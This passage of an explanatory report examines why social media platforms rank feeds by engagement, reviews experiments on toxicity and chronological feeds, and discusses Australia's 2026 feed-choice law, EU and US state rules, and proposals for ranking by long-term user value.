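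Toxicity may work differently. If its correlation with engagement is 0.3, then under the formula, penalising toxic posts helps retention only if their correlation with retention is below 0.09. Above that, the penalty loses the company users. In Cunningham's experience, demoting "sensitive" content, which includes abuse and hyper-partisan politics, often hurts retention. Platforms demote it anyway, partly from a sense of duty and partly because such content causes trouble with advertisers, regulators and the press.

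Participants said that some survey models tracked long-term retention, but the paper found no clear public evidence for this. There is also little public evidence on whether platforms can use broad surveys about well-being or polarization to steer a feed, and no agreed way to find the weights that maximise retention. Interviewed by Hendrix (2024) in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray says companies don't share such results because they treat them as trade secrets. The Integrity Institute's *Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a guide developed with Pinterest and the University of California, Berkeley, aims to help other platforms use these signals.

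### An experiment that hid toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) measured, without a company's help, how much engagement platforms lose when toxic content is removed. In the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube installed a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments from a random group of them for six weeks. The threshold was low, so the extension hid anything that its software predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

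According to a summary on ProMarket, a University of Chicago website, people spent about 9 per cent less time on Facebook when toxic posts were hidden from them. They also saw and clicked on fewer advertisements. Across the three platforms, an index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, with the largest effect on Facebook and the smallest on YouTube. People made up some of the lost time on other services, such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic, so the benefits might spread if a whole platform hid toxic posts.

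Cunningham doubted an early version of the paper, which reported that hiding the most toxic 7 per cent of Facebook content reduced total consumption there by 20 per cent. That would mean a surprisingly large drop of more than two posts for every post hidden. Cunningham also worried that different kinds of people might have dropped out of the two groups. The later estimate of 9 per cent measures time, not posts, so it doesn't settle the matter.

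Time on Facebook fell by a similar 7 per cent in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which makes a real loss more plausible. But time on X rose in that study, so the effect may depend on the platform. Hiding posts also differs from ranking, which would show other posts in their place, and the loss might be smaller if those posts were good.

The researchers then tested whether people were worse off without toxic posts. In a survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked participants how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts again. Participants asked for more money for some toxic posts, which suggests that they had clicked out of curiosity on things they would rather not have seen.

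### Money, measurement and time

Lost revenue is the obvious explanation for why platforms keep engagement as the objective. Facebook took in $86 billion in 2020, nearly all of it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. If revenue fell in line with visits, the 0.18 per cent fall from the political change would cost about $155 million a year, a loss Facebook accepted. A 9 per cent fall would cost nearly $8 billion, and it is hard to imagine any company choosing to lose that much.

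A company that acts alone may also send its users to a competitor, as happened in the toxicity experiment. If every platform made the same change, each would probably lose less.

But revenue can't fully explain why platforms have not replaced engagement. Cunningham estimates that content moderation often makes up around 5 per cent of platforms' costs, although its effect on retention is typically about 0.1 per cent or less. Platforms evidently pay for some things that do little to bring users back. A company seeking revenue should also adopt a quality score when it raises retention.

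Measurement problems explain some of the caution. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions of survey answers correlated at only about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation. People also rate most posts "worth your time", and Cunningham found that they often give misinformation the same rating. For bridging, progress towards the goal is hard to measure because ranking changes typically move polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

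These problems make it risky to rank by surveys or bridging alone, but not to include them among many terms in a ranking formula. Facebook's video ranking already includes survey predictions. Poor measurement also can't explain why Facebook weakened the "bad for the world" model, since the team had measured both its benefit and its drawback.

The clearest evidence that short tests mislead companies comes from three changes described by Cunningham and colleagues:

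| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed many quality scores from the ranking for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after a month | Less overall activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| YouTube added watch time to a ranking based on clicks | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |

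A two-week test would have favoured the wrong choice in all three cases. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse numbers now for a benefit that takes two years to appear. According to the Nieman Lab article, platforms normally lose their nerve and cancel such experiments too early.

All three examples concern clickbait and other low-quality content, though. Nobody has published evidence of a comparable recovery after a platform demoted hostility or ranked by cross-group approval. If Cunningham is right that sensitive content helps retention, a longer test of those changes might show that the loss persists.

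### Political accusations and office politics

Facebook's managers also worried about appearing biased. The company had found more far-right than far-left accounts and publishers in the United States, so even a rule against clickbait affected conservative posts more. Horwitz and Seetharaman report that this made many changes a "tough sell" to Kaplan, a former official in George W. Bush's White House. The policy team's objections ended work on a classifier for extremely polarized content.

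Roose and colleagues report that in 2020 policy staff also restricted a tool for demoting posts that provoke hateful comments, because it would mainly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, who ran the division responsible, denied that politics was the reason. He said the tool could punish publishers for their followers' behaviour, and that opponents could get a page demoted by flooding it with abuse. The second risk applies to any ranking that uses other people's reactions, including bridging.

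The fear even affected the language engineers used. Cunningham recalls that in 2020 Facebook told feed staff to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to talk about user preferences instead. According to a 2019 internal document quoted by Gizmodo (2022), employees usually had considerable leeway, but policy concerns became "significantly higher" when politics was involved.

This explanation fits the political cases well, but it can't explain why platforms rank recipes and dance videos by engagement. Fear of controversy can also lead a company to show less political content rather than better political content. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) studied 5.2 million posts from 40 news organisations and found that their visibility declined as Meta demoted news and political content. Demoting this content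 reduces the company's exposure to complaints without requiring it to decide which political posts are good.

The way Facebook organised its work made the other obstacles harder to overcome. Engineers can show steady progress at predicting clicks because the problem is well defined, whereas people disagree about what counts as quality. Any significant ranking change meant to reduce harm needed approval from the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments as well as engineering managers. Staff called this process "Eat Your Veggies". Lindsey Shepard, who helped set it up, defended it as a check on engineers who might let their own politics influence the platform.

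Facebook's Common Ground team, which worked on polarization, described some of its own proposals as "antigrowth". Its main supporter among senior executives, Chris Cox, left the company in 2019, and the team disbanded. But office politics probably affected how easily a proposal failed more than it affected the company's goals, since Zuckerberg was able to change the objective for the whole feed when he wanted to in 2018.

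### Do users or advertisers want a different feed?

Most users don't ask for an alternative to engagement ranking, at least through their settings. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, only a few per cent of people use ranking controls other than following accounts. But people rarely change any default, so this is weak evidence that they like the feed they have.

When Meta tested hiding like counts, 0.72 per cent of people used the feature if they had to turn it on, compared with 35 per cent if it was on by default. The default increased use almost fiftyfold, yet nearly two-thirds of people still turned the feature off. A company would learn much more from a similar test of ranking objectives than from counting how many people find a control in a menu.

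Advertisers pressure platforms mainly about abuse and other content that might embarrass their brands. A platform can meet that demand by filtering out the worst posts and still rank the rest by engagement. Advertisers have less reason to care whether users would endorse their feeds on reflection, as long as people see the ads and buy things.

### The case for keeping engagement

People who return to a service for years are probably getting something from it. Stray, who wants platforms to use other signals, accepts this in the interview with Hendrix and adds that people spend more of their time on things that matter to them. Engagement ranking also serves unusual tastes. It shows steam engines to someone who loves them, whether or not that content would win a panel's approval, get a high score from a survey model or appeal to people who usually disagree with that person.

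A social objective requires a company to decide what is good for people. Kaplan called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic", and in 2018 Facebook's managers told feed staff that priorities were moving from "societal good to individual value". A serious argument for their position is that when one company reaches billions of people, its idea of a healthy discussion becomes a form of political power that nobody voted for. Asking users doesn't always avoid the problem. Cunningham found that they often express fairly positive attitudes to content the platform would like to show less of.

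Continued use of a platform is limited evidence that people value it. They may stay because their friends or customers are there, and in the two-selves model a user can keep returning to a feed that has lost most of its value. In the toxicity study, people clicked on some posts that they would have asked for more money to read again.

Nor does engagement spare a company from making judgements. Somebody at Facebook decided that a comment was worth thirty likes.

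The case for ranking by engagement is strongest when a post affects only the person who sees it. If someone enjoys an hour of silly videos, a company needs a very good reason to overrule them. The case is weaker for political posts, because some of the harm falls on other people. When Polish parties wrote more attacks to suit Facebook's ranking, they changed the debate for voters who had never opened the app, and no measure of engagement includes those voters' interests.

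Facebook made roughly this distinction in 2021 when it removed comment and share predictions only for political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also ranked political and health content differently. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri want outside groups to help choose public measures of harmful conflict, so that a company doesn't have to rely on its own taste or its session counts. Companies would still have to supply the data and run the experiments, and they have little reason to do so if their competitors don't.

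## Laws on default feeds and the evidence on chronological order

A law could remove part of that problem, because it would bind every competitor. But so far, legislators have mostly regulated whether a feed is personalised and left companies to choose what it maximises.

### Australia's choice of default

Australia went furthest in 2026. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), a media release of 8 September, announced that social media platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed, either one that includes personalised recommendations or one that shows posts from the friends and creators they follow. According to Michigan Public's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026), the choice is for users over 16 on platforms such as Instagram, Facebook and TikTok.

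The plan's "following" option determines which accounts supply the posts but not their order, as GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) points out. A platform could therefore still rank them by predicted engagement. Rintoul reports in *Social media laws* that the communications minister, Anika Wells, ruled out turning recommendations off for everyone, and that people will instead choose in a pop-up box. The trade press's description of the plan as a move to "chronological defaults" is wrong about both the order and the default.

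Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, the legal basis for the plan, on 25 November 2026. The votes were 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The duty takes effect after 12 months, but passing the Act doesn't by itself oblige any platform to show the pop-up. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), allowed the minister to order particular services to provide "user empowerment tools", which let people manage how features such as recommendations work for them. *Digital duty of care*, an analysis by the law firm Mallesons, notes that the draft didn't mention the feed choice. The feed choice depends on rules the minister has yet to make, and the government has opened a consultation on them.

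Those rules will need careful definitions. The draft counted a service as having a "recommender feature" if it could select material using any information associated with a person's account. Read literally, that definition would cover even a chronological feed, because the list of accounts a person follows is such information.

A court can penalise a breach of the duty by up to A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Users can also sue companies directly, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026).

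Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, notes that Meta and other platforms usually answer proposals like this one by saying that people claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm but engage less when they get one. Most of the other objections concerned the wider duty. The US ambassador warned that vague definitions of harm would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Johnson and Ambrose (2026), writing for an American technology think tank in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, objected to the broad definitions and the right to sue. The opposition leader has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election, which gives companies some reason to do no more than the law requires.

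Other critics thought the feed choice too weak. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts wanted recommendations to stay off until a user turned them on. In Meta's test of hidden like counts, the default changed use almost fiftyfold, which suggests that this would make a very large difference. A compulsory pop-up falls between opt-out and opt-in, because nobody has to hunt for a setting but the wording and size of the buttons could still steer people. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026) includes the objection that an all-or-nothing switch ignores more nuanced preferences. For example, someone may want recommended recipes but no recommended politics.

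### The EU and the American states

The European Union's Digital Services Act has a similar but weaker rule. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that isn't based on profiling, which roughly means using personal data to infer someone's interests or behaviour. The personalised feed can remain the default.

A feed that doesn't profile users can still rank videos by engagement. TikTok's unprofiled option, introduced in 2023, replaced personal recommendations with videos that were popular locally and around the world. It still favors whatever attracts the most attention, but no longer tailors the selection to each user.

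Letting users choose a feed also has little effect if the app does not save their choice. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep their choice of a feed not based on profiling, because the apps had been switching them back to the personalised one. Australia's plan is meant to avoid this problem by changing the default.

California and New York passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for people under 18. Both prohibit "addictive feeds" unless a parent consents, but allow posts from accounts the minor has chosen to follow. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own challenges. From 1 January 2027, California's law requires companies to take steps to establish users' ages; until then, they have to act only when they know that a user is a minor.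 New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. The office published draft rules in September 2025.

| | Who gets the alternative | What the platform must do | Feed if the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (rules pending) | Users over 16 | Ask each user to choose a default | Depends on the rules |
| European Union | All users of very large platforms | Offer an option without profiling | Personalised |
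| California and New York | Minors | Get a parent's consent before personalising | Not personalised |

None of these laws requires a platform to rank by diversity, reflective preference or bridging.

### Why laws name a switch and not an objective

A regulator can test an off switch for the recommended feed on a phone by choosing the "Following" feed one day and checking whether the app still opens to it the next. To check that a platform "ranks by what users value", the regulator would need the value formula, its weights and evidence that the predictions are accurate. Knowing that the company uses surveys wouldn't be enough, because their weight might be too small to affect the ranking.

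American free-speech law is another obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform's choices about which posts to include and how to arrange them can be protected expression, and that a state may not override those choices to get the balance of views it prefers. A law that required more viewpoint diversity, or more posts that both parties like, would come close to doing that. A rule about the use of personal data is easier to defend because it applies whatever the posts are about.

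The court did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. If the protection doesn't extend to them, a platform that ranks purely by predicted clicks could have a weaker claim to it than one that deliberately promotes constructive posts, and the engagement feed would be easier for governments to regulate.

Legislators would also have to agree on what a good feed is. Australia's opposition called a law about serious harm "authoritarian" and a "blank check for political censorship". The same parliament seems unlikely to agree on which political divides a feed should bridge. Wells avoided the question by presenting the plan as a matter of choice. She said in *Doorstop Canberra*, an Australian Government transcript of her remarks to reporters, that keeping the algorithm "should be their choice, not big tech's choice".

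The EU partly avoids this problem because the Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to assess the risks their systems pose to elections, public debate and fundamental rights, and to reduce them, if necessary by adapting their recommender systems. A platform could meet that duty with bridging, a penalty for toxicity or a method that doesn't exist yet. But the duty doesn't specify how much improvement is enough. Australia's duty probably won't cover these risks at all, because the draft defined safety in terms of harmful content and conduct, according to an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026).

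### What happens when the algorithm goes off

An off switch could still be a good remedy if chronological feeds were better for people or for politics. The largest test is *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023). It was part of the same collaboration with Meta as the experiment on like-minded sources. For three months around the 2020 US election, the researchers gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and left the others with the usual ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

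People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language and more posts from politically moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. But on both platforms, they also saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources, since the ranking that promotes engaging posts also demotes unreliable ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, these changes had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

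The comparison feed was somewhat unusual because Facebook briefly gave more weight to publishers' quality scores after that election. The chronological feed might have done better against Facebook's ordinary ranking, at least on untrustworthy content.

The experiment also tested only the removal of the algorithm, from people who had mostly used it for years. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested switching in both directions on X, which let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological tab. They asked 4,965 active American users which feed they had been using, then randomly assigned each of them to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between users assigned to switch and users who started on the same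 feed and were assigned to stay. Bold figures are significant at the 5 per cent level.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | **+5.2** | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | **+4.7** | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | **+5.5** | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | **+7.4** | −0.8 |
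| Followed conservative accounts | **+3.7** | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the policy and news questions, with a margin of error of about 0.08. Switching it off did not move them back, and a small sample can't explain this, because that comparison involved three times as many people as the first. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party identification.

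The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm has a lasting effect on which accounts people follow. It promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional news media, and people who saw its recommendations began to follow conservative activists. When they later turn the algorithm off, their chronological feed still includes posts from those accounts.

The evidence on followed accounts supports this explanation, but the two groups also differed from the start. X made the algorithmic feed the default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen to switch and may react differently to recommendations. Researchers could separate the two explanations by turning the algorithm on for a group of chronological users and then off again for a random half of them. X has also changed its algorithm since 2023, so the effect may no longer be rightward, but the persistence of followed accounts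 could matter on any platform.

For Australia, this suggests that the choice of feed may matter more to new users than to existing ones. Someone who has used Instagram for ten years would switch to a feed of accounts that the algorithm helped them choose. A new user has no such accounts yet, but sees nothing until they follow somebody. If the platform suggests whom to follow, its recommender influences the feed from the first day, so the rules might need to cover those suggestions too.

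More people may want such a feed than the few per cent who typically use ranking controls. On X, 24 per cent of the people who completed the pre-treatment survey were already using the chronological feed.

Chronological order is easy to understand, and it showed people less anger and hostility in the Twitter audit and a fairer sample of posts on Bluesky. But neither the Meta experiment nor the one on X found that it made people less hostile to the other party. Legislators can reasonably require it to give people more control, but the evidence doesn't support requiring it to reduce polarization.

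### A duty to serve long-term value

Moehring and colleagues go further, proposing that platforms offer at least one feed designed for long-term user value and make such a feed the default for minors. A short companion paper, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), defines this value as users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", which is close to reflective preference. The definition is deliberately broad so that each platform can find its own way to meet it.

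The paper treats the preferences people express through controls and settings as the most reliable evidence of what they want. Since few people use controls, a platform may also rely on the accounts someone follows, on surveys, or on predictions of how other users would have answered those surveys. It could also ask a small group of users to study the system in depth, then apply their conclusions to everyone. Engagement alone isn't enough, so a company that wants to count long comments as a sign of value, for instance, would have to show that they match what users say they want.

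That condition matters because the paper also accepts signals that are "deliberative, clear, or onerous". Writing a comment takes effort, so Facebook could have defended its 2018 formula on those grounds, but it would have had more trouble producing the survey evidence.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests that outsiders check compliance by surveying users about whether they regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control of it. A regulator could combine this with the year-long comparison groups that Moehring and colleagues want platforms to maintain. Suppose 30 per cent of people with the engagement feed regret their time on the app, and the company says its new feed reduces this to 27 per cent. The regulator would need about 3,500 answers from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A large platform has easily enough users for this, and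 the regulator wouldn't have to inspect the weights in the ranking formula.

Regret is an imperfect measure. People may regret an hour on an app because they had work to do, even if the videos were good. Those who regretted their time most may have quit the app before the survey. A company could also improve its score by making the feed more soothing without making it more useful. The regulator would therefore need to track several outcomes over time, including how many people quit and why.

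The paper suggests that the list of accounts a user follows could indicate long-term preferences, but on X this list partly reflected what the algorithm had promoted. A platform could give more weight to accounts that the user had searched for by name than to accounts it had recommended.

A duty of this kind probably has a better chance in an American court than a bridging requirement, because it doesn't favour any viewpoint. A company could still argue that the government was telling it how to arrange speech. Requiring the comparison groups and published results without dictating the ranking would interfere less and still show whether users regretted the feed they had been given.

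Even full compliance would not address a feed's effects on people other than the user. For example, a regulator who asked users what they regret might find very little wrong with a feed full of attacks on their political opponents.
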